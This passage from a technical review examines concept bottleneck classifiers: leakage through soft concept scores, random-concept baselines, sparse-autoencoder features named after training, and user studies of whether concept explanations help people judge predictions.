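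They also checked whether the bird models' detectors respond to the right part of an image, using saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that most affect a detector's output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. Jointly and independently trained models both had this problem, and three ways of computing the maps gave similar results for leg colour.

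One likely reason is that every bird of a species has the same recorded attributes, so a detector that recognises the species from its head will also give the right leg colour. But saliency maps are not conclusive evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may be unsuitable for concept bottlenecks. A more direct test would change only the colour of the bird's legs in a photograph.

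### Random words and a limit of five

Models that take their concepts from language models have a similar problem. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared bird descriptions written by GPT-3 with random combinations of one to five English words. A classifier was equally accurate with 512 descriptions or 512 random combinations, but with 64 of each, the random combinations made it much less accurate than the descriptions did. Schmalwasser and colleagues also found that as they added random projections, accuracy approached that of a network without a bottleneck.

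Vision-language models may also give high scores to concepts unrelated to an image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares four such models on ImageNet photographs, using a list of relevant concepts and a list of random strings. The model with the widest range of scores gave high scores to entries from both lists.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how well random concepts can work. Suppose that a network produces d features and that each of k concept scores is a randomly weighted sum of them. For any linear head on the original features, with weights w, there is a head on the random concepts whose expected squared error in reproducing its score is at most

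λ × (1 − k/d) × (sum of w²) if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

Here λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, 512 random concepts lower this limit by a quarter and 1,536 lower it by three quarters.

To limit leakage, Srivastava and colleagues restrict the number of effective concepts, which they define as the average number of non-zero weights per class. They recommend comparing models at five, which is also few enough for a person to check. Listing only the five largest weights of a denser head is not enough, because the smaller weights can also affect predictions. When they removed all but the five largest weights from a label-free bird model of the kind they used for comparison, 49.21% of its predictions changed.

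Their own model, VLG-CBM, also gets its concept labels in a different way. A language model again lists the features of each class, but an object detector called Grounding DINO then tries to draw a box around each one in the training images. Features that it never finds drop off the list. The rest become training labels for the concept detectors. These are the accuracies with five effective concepts:

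| Images | Network | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

Under this limit, random concepts are usually much less accurate, much as random phrases failed in concept flow models whose nodes had few of them. The last row is an exception, because random concepts on ResNet-18 features were about seven points less accurate than VLG-CBM but 15 points more accurate than the label-free model. Training can choose the five most useful of 512 random mixtures for each species, and five seem to be enough if the features already separate the species well. Anyone who uses this measure should therefore report the result for random concepts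 on the same network.

Using only a few concepts does not prevent their scores from carrying unnamed information if a single concept can stand for a whole class. In VLG-CBM, the object detector looks only for features listed for the image's own class. If "striped tail" is listed for just one species, photographs of other species never get that label, even when they show a striped tail. The concept detector then learns to recognise the species instead of the tail. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* demonstrates this by replacing all the concept names with random text. VLG-CBM could still predict the right class from one or two concepts.

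### Soft scores only at the leaves

In a tree, it is possible to see where the head relies on soft scores. The obvious way to find out would be to fit one tree to hard concepts and another to soft scores and compare them. But a different threshold at the root sends different images down each branch, and the two trees may have little in common below it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo avoid this with a mixed tree, which they build in four steps:

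1. They train the concept detectors, and separately fit a tree that predicts the true labels from the recorded hard concepts. Each leaf must contain a minimum number of training examples.
2. They calibrate the detectors' probabilities, so that a concept is present in about 70% of the cases where its score is 0.7.
3. For the examples in each leaf, they replace the hard values of the concepts tested on the path with soft scores. All other concepts stay hard.
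4. They try to fit a new tree to these examples, with the same minimum per leaf. If it finds a useful split, it becomes a subtree that replaces the leaf.

The hard concepts could not split the leaf any further under the same minimum, so Ragkousis and Parbhoo attribute any new split to the soft scores. They measure leakage by the split's information gain, as in the woodpecker calculation. If a leaf has no subtree, the path to it still uses only hard tests.

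They tested the method on three tasks. For birds, they kept only 45 of the usual 112 concepts to simulate an incomplete list. The second task was to recognise handwritten digits from properties of their shape, such as thickness and slant. In the third, the model predicted from the condition of six organ systems whether patients in intensive care would survive. All the models in this table except the black box use the same separately trained detectors:

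| Model | Birds | Digits | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on hard concepts | 46.51% | 47.20% | 81.65% |
| Mixed tree | 47.39% | 49.62% | 82.05% |
| Tree on soft scores throughout | 55.59% | 48.42% | 83.05% |
| Entropy-Net on soft scores | 65.23% | 52.26% | 83.34% |
| Black box | 84.35% | 99.99% | 92.74% |

On birds, the subtrees added less than one point, while using soft scores throughout the tree added nine. Leakage may not explain all of the larger gain, because the soft tree could also adapt to the detectors' mistakes, as in sequential training, whereas the hard tree had learned from recorded concepts. A tree fitted to the detectors' hard outputs would separate the two effects.

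On birds, Entropy-Net was almost ten points more accurate than the soft tree, but its logical formulas, which look like "white breast and not black wings", matched its predictions only 46.87% of the time. Ragkousis and Parbhoo explain that when concepts are missing, the formulas lack the conditions needed to separate similar species, so one photograph can satisfy the formulas of several. Used as a classifier, the formulas scored 42.37% on a measure that averages over the species. The soft tree is the better choice for someone who wants to know what the model will do, because its paths always give its actual prediction.

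To show leakage path by path, the researchers used a smaller task with only the digits 6, 8 and 9. The tree had 15 paths, and soft scores from the separately trained detectors extended three of them. The researchers also built subtrees from the scores of a jointly trained model. These are four of the paths, with the gain of each added split in brackets:

| Path | Hard tree | Separately trained scores | Jointly trained scores |
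|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.82% | 45.76% (0.054 and 0.006 bits) | 60.45% (0.191 and 0.191 bits) |
| 7 | 37.39% | 41.73% (0.111 bits) | 37.39% (no split) |
| 9 | 52.57% | 52.57% (no split) | 90.72% (0.795 bits) |
| 14 | 44.91% | 57.70% (0.230 bits) | 80.65% (0.968 bits) |

With jointly trained scores, the information gain from the split on path 14 was close to 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no test. On the full digit task, joint training with a low weight on concept errors made the scores much better at predicting the digit but worse at measuring its shape. The mixed tree's accuracy rose from 49.62% to 83.16%, while the detectors' accuracy fell from 89.94% to 83.38%.

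The measured leakage also depends on the minimum size of a leaf. For the intensive-care patients, with at least 150 patients per leaf, a subtree split one group by whether the detector was more than 80% confident that kidney function was moderately impaired. With a minimum of 70, the hard tree could split the same group by the condition of the heart and circulation, and the leakage disappeared. With a minimum of 30, a different soft split appeared, in which patients were more likely to survive if the detector was more than 90% confident that their kidneys were in severe condition. Ragkousis and Parbhoo take such implausible rules as a sign of errors in the concept labels. For the birds, they set the minimum to one photograph, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

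The total gain was smaller for lists that included more groups of bird concepts. This agrees with the earlier experiment with three properties, in which a model missing one concept used the scores of the other two to make up for it.

### Correcting a leaky score

Leakage can cause a correct intervention to make predictions worse. In the woodpecker example, the cut at 0.7 labels 17 of the 20 birds correctly. Suppose a birdwatcher confirms that every bird has a solid breast and sets all the scores to 1. All the scores are now above the cut, so the tree labels all 20 birds "red-headed", and only ten labels are right. In a mixed tree, this can happen only at leaves with a subtree.

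A residual branch lets information that the concepts miss bypass them, but this information is unnamed. More recent remedies try to remove unwanted information from the scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but does not stop it from containing other information. They add a term to the training loss that penalizes any information in a score beyond what its concept requires.

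Galliamov and colleagues penalize all the concept scores together. Let X be the image, Z the network's features, C the concept scores and Y the label. Their training tries to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β × I(X; C)

The first two terms reward scores that preserve the features' information about the concepts and that help predict the label. The last term penalizes information about the image, and β sets its weight. One version of the penalty replaces the last term with simpler quantities, and the other estimates it directly.

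On the bird photographs, the penalty lowered a standard measure of impurity within single concepts from 4.69 to about 2.0 for a jointly trained model with soft concepts. For a model with hard concepts and independent training, it lowered the measure from 3.77 to 3.58 or 3.69, a change smaller than the variation between runs. It is not entirely clear how the penalty works. Galliamov and colleagues found that some models without it retained less information about the images than models with it. They suggest that ordinary training discards useful information as well as useless information. They tried six values of β without a conclusive result and settled on 0.5.

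To test interventions, they replaced randomly chosen groups of scores with the true concept values and averaged the accuracy over all numbers of corrected groups. They also repeated the test after replacing some of the concepts with noise. These are the averages for the jointly trained soft model on birds:

| Concepts replaced with noise | No penalty | Simplified penalty | Direct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
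| 0 | 54.4% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| 16 | 50.7% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| 32 | 46.1% | 52.9% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 32.1% | 30.5% | 29.3% |

With intact concepts, the penalty raised average accuracy by 10 to 11 points. Galliamov and colleagues report that accuracy rises steadily with each corrected group when the penalty is used, but dips partway through for the soft joint model without it. The averages don't quite fit this account, because the model with the simplified penalty was 72.7% accurate without any corrections in their main comparison, and accuracy that rises steadily from there can't average 65.6%. Either the corrections lowered accuracy at some point or the two experiments used differently trained models.

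The results for AwA2, the collection of animal photographs, are more consistent. Without the penalty, giving the model true concept values lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to an average of 84.8%. The model trained with the penalty improved with these corrections, from roughly 87.5% to an average of about 92%.

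## Do automatically discovered features make good inputs to a simple classifier?

Most of the leaky scores described so far came from detectors trained to match a list of concepts written in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in a network's activations without such a list. A simple classifier takes these patterns as inputs, and the patterns are named only afterward. A wrong name can therefore make the explanation of every label wrong without changing any of the labels.

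### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder computes its features z from the activations x, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

z = max(0, E x + b)

x̂ = D z

Training adjusts the weights E and D and the constants b. Some autoencoders keep most features at zero by using the penalty described earlier, and others do so by retaining only the k largest features.

In an invented example with two activations and three features, the features have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), which are used for both detecting and rebuilding. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the feature values are 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. If k is 1, the autoencoder keeps only C and rebuilds x exactly, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). With only A and B, it would have needed both. The autoencoder has more features than there are activations because having more directions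 makes it more likely that a few of them fit any given input.

### One headline, from words to label

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a language model that sorts AG News articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes 768 activations for each token at the chosen layer. The autoencoder turns these into 6,144 features and keeps the eight with the largest values. One feature responds to sports statistics.

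A feature has a separate value for every token, but a classifier of whole articles needs one value per article. The usual solution is to take the largest. Here are two invented features for the headline "Shares in the football club rose after it won the cup":

| Token | Sports results | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0 | 3.0 |
| club | 1.2 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 2.4 |
| won | 2.0 | 0 |
| cup | 1.6 | 0 |
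| Largest value | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Kerrigan and colleagues use such values to inspect the existing model and don't fit a new one. Stammer and colleagues do fit one, in *AnyBottle*, so the remaining steps follow their method. They divide each value by a high percentile of that feature's values in the training data, which puts strong and weak features on a similar scale. If the percentiles are 2.5 and 4, the headline gets 0.8 for sports results and 0.75 for share prices. A linear head with invented weights then gives

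sports: 4 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.75 = 2.45

business: −1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.75 = 2.95

and the label is "business". A tree would compare the same two values with thresholds. Either way, the largest value discards how often a feature occurs, so an article that mentions a share price once can look the same as one about nothing else.

The first difficulty with 6,144 features is knowing which to look at. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, SAEfarer, ranks them by the model's predictions and errors on the articles where they occur. If a feature occurs in 200 articles and the model labels 30 of these "business" when they are really about technology, the feature scores 15% for that mistake. The ranking shows only an association, and the model may not use the feature at all.

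Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried the tool on the news model for half an hour each. They generally found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning. Others were hard to reproduce because a feature's value on a phrase depends on the surrounding text, so the same phrase typed in alone could give a different result. The tool showed only short excerpts, so when a feature had a high error rate, the students could not always tell whether the model or the article's recorded label was wrong.

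### Image features that receive names after training

Rao and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on the CLIP features of CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images. They then used its features unchanged for four other collections and fitted only a new linear head for each, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. These are the accuracies with CLIP's ResNet-50:

| Images | Linear head on CLIP's features | Label-free model | Discover-then-name |
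|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3% | 67.5% | 72.9% |
| Places365 | 53.4% | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 65.1% | 67.5% |

The label-free model used a separate list of concepts for each task, whereas the autoencoder was trained without information about any of the tasks. LaBo, another model with task-specific lists, was slightly more accurate on the two CIFAR collections. But the tests with random concepts showed that accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly. Rao and colleagues also chose their training settings by performance on held-out images, not by how few concepts a reader would have to check.

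Each name is the closest match in a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be more precise than the vocabulary. Two features both got the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary gave each feature the right name. Removing "bridge" produced names such as "prague" and "lisbon", cities with bridges of these kinds. Even with the full vocabulary, some names make sense only if interpreted generously. For one photograph of a junkyard, "toaster" was among the leading concepts, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the corroded metal surfaces.

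They also asked people whether the images that activate a feature most strongly have something in common, and whether the feature's name describes it. The autoencoder's features were rated clearly higher than CLIP's original ones. Ratings were lower for features whose vectors were further from their name's vector, and some of these features had no recognisable meaning.

A feature's name can fit its strongest activations but be wrong for most of the others. Suppose a feature is above 5 for 20 photographs of sailing boats and around 1 for 400 photographs of tents, gables and other pale triangles. Anyone who looks at the top 20 will call it "sailing boat", but that name is right for fewer than 5% of the photographs in which the feature is active. The linear head multiplies all 420 values by the same weight, so an explanation of its prediction for a campsite can list the feature's contribution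 correctly but under the misleading name "sailing boat".

In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce Rao and colleagues' results. They confirmed the main ideas, though not to the extent originally reported. Many active features did not match their assigned names, and the researchers conclude that the model's explanations lack faithfulness. They then changed how the method aligns features with words, which made the concepts significantly more interpretable to participants in a user study but slightly reduced accuracy.

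Better names don't help if a feature has no single meaning or if the concept someone needs is missing. Kulkarni (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that most autoencoder features in vision models are hard to interpret or hard to use for steering a model's output. Kulkarni proposes removing these features and adding detectors for concepts the user specifies, which again requires a list of concepts written in advance.

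### Choosing a few features out of thousands

Checking thousands of names by hand is impractical, but a person can check a hundred. To get down to that number, *AnyBottle* starts from a black-box teacher and adds one feature per round:

1. It fits the features chosen so far to the teacher's outputs by least squares and records the remaining difference, R, for every input.
2. It takes the inputs with the largest differences and finds the words or image regions that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck.
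3. It lists the features that are active there and keeps those that recur across several inputs.
4. It adds the feature whose values c have the highest score |c · R| / |c|.

Suppose the differences on four articles are 2, 2, 0 and 0. A feature with the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 scores 4/√2 ≈ 2.83, while one with the value 1 on all four articles scores 4/2 = 2. The division gives a higher score to the feature that occurs only where the bottleneck falls short. In an experiment with ten easily distinguished classes of photographs, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

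The final head also learns to work with only the first few features. At each training step, the method picks a random position and sets all features after it to zero. The finished model can then add features one by one and stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two features to identify a gorilla with 90% confidence and 14 to identify a polar bear with 95% confidence. The same model can therefore give short explanations for easy images.

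The same recipe works for text, with a language model supplying the activations. This makes it a concept bottleneck on top of a language model. Stammer and colleagues mention two earlier text bottlenecks, one that prompts a language model for new concepts after seeing misclassified examples, and another that ranks discovered concepts by importance. On text, they compare their own method with a linear classifier on all the active features of the autoencoder. The second collection consists of sentences from medical abstracts, and the teacher was a small neural network trained for each task:

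| Texts | Model | Features | Accuracy | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | all active features | 31,477 | 90.4% | 0.33 |
| | *AnyBottle* | 94 | 90.4% | 0.47 |
| Medical abstracts | all active features | 25,893 | 73.6% | 0.45 |
| | *AnyBottle* | 100 | 76.0% | 0.53 |

Classifiers using about a hundred features did as well as or better than those using tens of thousands. The features' descriptions were less successful. To compute the description score, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses that description to predict the feature's values on new texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. A correlation of 0.5 means that the description accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the feature's values, so even the selected features vary in many ways that their descriptions don't explain.

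The teacher also limits how good the selected features can be. When the teacher on AG News was a general language model with no training for that task, *AnyBottle* chose 30 features and reached 70.5%, while a linear classifier on all active features reached 88.3%. On a skin lesion recognition task, the method needed 135 features to reach 90% of the bottleneck's best accuracy. And if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the method looks for features that reproduce it, though Stammer and colleagues argue that a person is more likely to notice the shortcut when reviewing a short list of features.

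### Compared with an ordinary linear probe

If autoencoder features are the concepts that a language model works with, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples and cope better with bad data than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. They took the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, at the last token of each text. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

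The baselines used the raw activations and included logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour method, a small neural network and XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many decision trees. Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. To avoid selecting methods by their test results, they chose the best method for each task on validation data, then checked whether adding the autoencoder to the options improved test AUC.

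With plenty of balanced data, validation favoured the autoencoder on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it as an option slightly lowered average test performance. It also brought no meaningful average gain when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, autoencoder features had no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression on raw activations.

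An earlier report by researchers at Anthropic found a small advantage for autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the report's baseline was weak. When they took each feature's largest value over all tokens, as in the headline example, the autoencoder won on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% when it used only the last token. But the autoencoder was then using the whole text, while the baseline still used only one token. When the baseline also used every token, with learned weights, the autoencoder's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

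These results concern performance, and a classifier with 16 named inputs might still be preferable to a slightly better one with thousands of unnamed inputs. But they do undermine the idea that the features are the natural units of the language model's knowledge. A translation test provides further evidence against that idea. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature had detected an English expression rather than the idea of a living room, which English examples alone would not have shown.

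Kantamneni and colleagues, Rao and colleagues, and Stammer and colleagues did not fit trees to the autoencoder features, so their figures describe only linear models. Bad names could be more or less of a problem in a tree, depending on its thresholds. For the "sailing boat" feature, a threshold of 5 would exclude the tents, while a threshold of zero would admit all of them.

### Cues that nobody listed

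The best argument for discovered features is that they can reveal patterns a person listing concepts would have left out. One of the 113 tasks was to tell human writing from text generated by ChatGPT. A single feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation achieved an AUC of 0.82. In this dataset, the generated texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A person listing concepts for the task might have suggested formal tone or repetition, but probably not whether the text ends in a space.

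Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled as correct in a standard dataset of grammar judgements. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Where the two differed, the single feature matched the majority vote more often than a logistic regression on the raw activations did.

In both cases, however, Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same problem without an autoencoder. For the generated texts, they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The autoencoder's advantage is that it splits a classifier's evidence into several features that a person can inspect one by one, whereas a probe has only one direction. Public websites also already describe many features, but some descriptions are wrong. One feature that identified places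 in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Rao and colleagues used discovered features to correct a classifier as well as to inspect it. They trained a model to separate land birds from water birds on photographs in which every land bird was on land and every water bird on water. The head used only five concepts per class. The researchers then kept only the concepts related to birds, or removed exactly those:

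| Test photographs | All concepts | Bird concepts only | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

Without the bird concepts, the model still correctly labelled most of the photographs that had familiar backgrounds, so it must have been using the scenery. Keeping only the bird concepts helped most where the background was misleading, but accuracy on water birds was still 20 points lower on land than on water. One explanation is that some features named after birds also respond to water, and deleting concepts by name can't remove that response.

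### Using class labels to train the autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder learns its features without regard to any task. In *ClasSAE* (2026), Stępień, Mazur and colleagues add class labels to the training. They also train a table that assigns features to classes. The assignments are limited to an average of 40 classes per feature, so one feature may belong to a single class and another to many. An image's score for a class is, roughly, the share of its active features that belong to that class. If eight features are active, and six belong to "Siamese cat" and three to "tabby", the scores are 0.75 and 0.375. The class with the highest score becomes the label, without a separate classification head.

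*ClasSAE* was trained on CLIP's image vectors for ImageNet, with 16,384 features. The most accurate of its three versions labelled 79.9% of the validation images correctly. When the table was instead built afterwards, for six ordinary autoencoders, the best reached 76.0%. With random class labels, *ClasSAE*'s accuracy fell to 0.1%, so the result depends on the classes. The most accurate version reconstructs CLIP's vectors less well, however, accounting for 86.4% of their variation, while several ordinary autoencoders account for 97% or more. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative, a linear head fitted to the same features.

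These labels are of limited use as explanations. Saying an image is a Siamese cat because six of its features belong to "Siamese cat" is close to circular, and someone still has to find out whether a feature responds to blue eyes or dark ears. Favoring features that separate the classes may also produce features that stand for a whole class, as happened with the concept detectors in VLG-CBM.

### Would another autoencoder give the same reasons?

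Suppose every sports article in a collection is about either football or tennis, and is also either a match report or news about a player. One autoencoder might find features for "football" and "tennis", and another might find features for "match report" and "player news". A classifier could predict "sports" from either pair and get the same articles right. For a report on a football cup final, the prediction would be based on the "football" feature with the first pair and the "match report" feature with the second. Both explanations are true, and we can't use accuracy to choose between them.

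*ClasSAE*'s accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2 points over five training runs with different random starting points, but the runs may still have found different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared features directly in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on a language model's activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched each one's features with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million.

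Every feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activations. Ghosh and colleagues paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible, once for each kind of direction. A feature has the same partner if both pairings agree, and it is a close match if both cosines are also above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B with two types of autoencoder, a ReLU autoencoder, which uses a penalty, and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values in each batch of inputs:

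| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: close match | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Having the same partner is weak evidence on its own that paired features respond to similar text. In one such pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both responded to comparative words followed by "than".

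Even with 50 million training tokens, most features had no close match in the reference. Yet the autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well and were nearly as useful for classification, so good performance is not evidence that the features are reproducible. In one configuration, single-feature classifiers were 75.6% accurate when the autoencoder was trained on 5 million tokens, 79.7% with 50 million and 80.5% with 500 million.

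The experiment varied the amount of data but not the random starting point. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points learn substantially different features. However, they also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who report that the unstable features carry little information for prediction and together cover much the same part of the activation space each time. If that holds generally, the features with the largest weights in a classifier may be more stable than average. To check this for a given classifier, one would have to train several autoencoders and see which reasons recur.

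A linear head on discovered features computes its labels from those features, so it correctly describes the classifier's last step despite this instability. It is much weaker evidence that the underlying network "thinks in" these concepts, because a second autoencoder trained on the same network could find a different set.

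## Do concept explanations help people judge predictions?

Leaky scores and misnamed features matter most when someone uses an explanation to make a decision. Studies of whether explanations help people measure four different outcomes:

- predicting the model's label from an input and an explanation
- deciding the case correctly, judged by the true label
- noticing the model's errors, which in a task with two labels means choosing the other label when the model is wrong
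- trusting the model, judged by a questionnaire or by how often people follow its labels

### Why one outcome can improve without another

Suppose a model labels ten emails and gets two wrong. A person who copies every label and a person who rejects both wrong labels and two correct ones would each decide eight cases correctly, but only the second would notice the errors. Either might be good at predicting the model's labels, because predicting a label doesn't require knowing whether it is right. The TreeICE study, in which people predicted a network's label better from trees than from linear explanations, is therefore weak evidence that trees improve decisions.

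Higher trust isn't always better. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review which argues that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. An explanation that increases trust improves decisions if people had been rejecting correct labels, but worsens them if it makes wrong labels look plausible. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review covering many kinds of explanation, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and, counted separately, improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies.

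Some evaluations measure none of the four outcomes. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), a radiologist rated a model's reasoning on 20 breast-imaging cases, including whether the model interpreted each concept correctly and resolved conflicts between benign and malignant signs. High ratings would show that the reasoning looks sound to an expert, but not that it helps radiologists make better diagnoses.

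### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments that measured participants' decisions, the errors they noticed and their trust. In the first, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. In the second, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Both models used six concepts and a logistic regression as the head. For emails, "problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" pointed to fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" pointed to a legitimate message.

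Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model had labelled correctly, and got no feedback on their answers. One group worked alone, and a second saw the model's label. A third also saw six boxes, blue for detected concepts and grey for the others. The fourth group could click on the boxes to change the concepts and see whether the label changed. These are the shares of correct answers:

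| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Someone who copied the model every time would have scored 80%. With emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the three did not differ significantly. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. This doesn't establish that concepts are better than a label, because neither group differed significantly from the one that saw only the label.

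When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its label and the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This 13-point gain barely shows in the overall figures because the model was wrong on only two emails in ten, so it adds just 2.6 points to overall accuracy. People working alone did about as well on these emails as people who saw concepts. The concepts seem to have prevented the harm caused by seeing only a wrong label, without making people better at spotting fraud than they already were.

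With sparrows, by contrast, the concepts helped because people followed correct labels more often. When the model was right, people working alone were correct 74% of the time, people who saw the label 85%, and people who also saw the concepts 90%. When it was wrong, the overall averages imply that these groups were correct about 69%, 55% and 50% of the time. None of the differences on wrong labels was statistically significant, though the one between people working alone and people who saw the concepts came close (p = 0.058). There is no sign that merely seeing the concepts helped anyone notice errors.

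### When changing a concept helped

In both experiments, participants were more likely to change a concept if the model had got it wrong. With emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, and with sparrows, 33% and 5%. With sparrows, their answers were also more accurate when they had changed a concept, at 88% compared with 79% for the other photographs. With emails, their accuracy was about the same whether they had changed a concept (82%) or not (83%).

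One possible reason is that correcting concepts could do little to improve the email model's accuracy. Giving its head the recorded concepts instead of the detected ones raised accuracy only from 92.3% to 93% on 1,000 test emails. For sparrows, the same change raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100% on the 59 test photographs. Participants who corrected a sparrow's concepts therefore had a good chance of seeing a wrong label change to the right one, but correcting an email's concepts would probably have left most of the model's errors in place.

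About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% of people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). On photographs that the model had labelled wrongly, accuracy rose from 60% to 65%, which Bogani and colleagues interpret as greater resistance to the model's errors, though it is still no better than the roughly 69% implied for people working alone. But people who change concepts may be more motivated than those who don't, and Bogani and colleagues could not remove the less motivated people from the label-only group. They acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails.

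Trust didn't rise with accuracy, as the questionnaire's overall trust score did not differ significantly between groups in either experiment. But people who did change concepts agreed less than the label-only group with one statement, that the system can do the task better than a novice (median 4 instead of 5 with sparrows and 3.5 instead of 4 with emails, on a seven-point scale). Seeing the detectors' mistakes may have made people more sceptical. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could only look at the concepts tended to reject correct labels more often when more of the concepts were wrong. This tendency was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the result for people who could change the concepts, who showed no such tendency.

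Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and when people interact with them. Two of the researchers initially agreed on 90% of their annotations for the sparrow concepts but only 74% for the email concepts, which supports the view that the sparrow concepts were clearer. But the experiments can't separate the effects of the first two conditions, because the sparrow task was also less familiar. The tasks also differed in how useful corrections were.

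The researchers also renamed some of the sparrow concepts to make them easier to understand, but the detector for "crested head" had been trained on labels for a brown crown, and the one for "warm-coloured eyebrow" on labels for the colour of the nape. Participants who looked for a crest were checking a different property from the one the detector had learned, so some apparent detection errors may have come from the new names. The explanations might have helped more if the names had matched the detectors more closely.

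### How many concepts people can work with

Six concepts are enough to separate two species, but many classifiers use far more. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied the effect of longer concept lists on 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. The interface used their answers to compute a linear explanation's scores for four scene classes. Another group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

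| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's label predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
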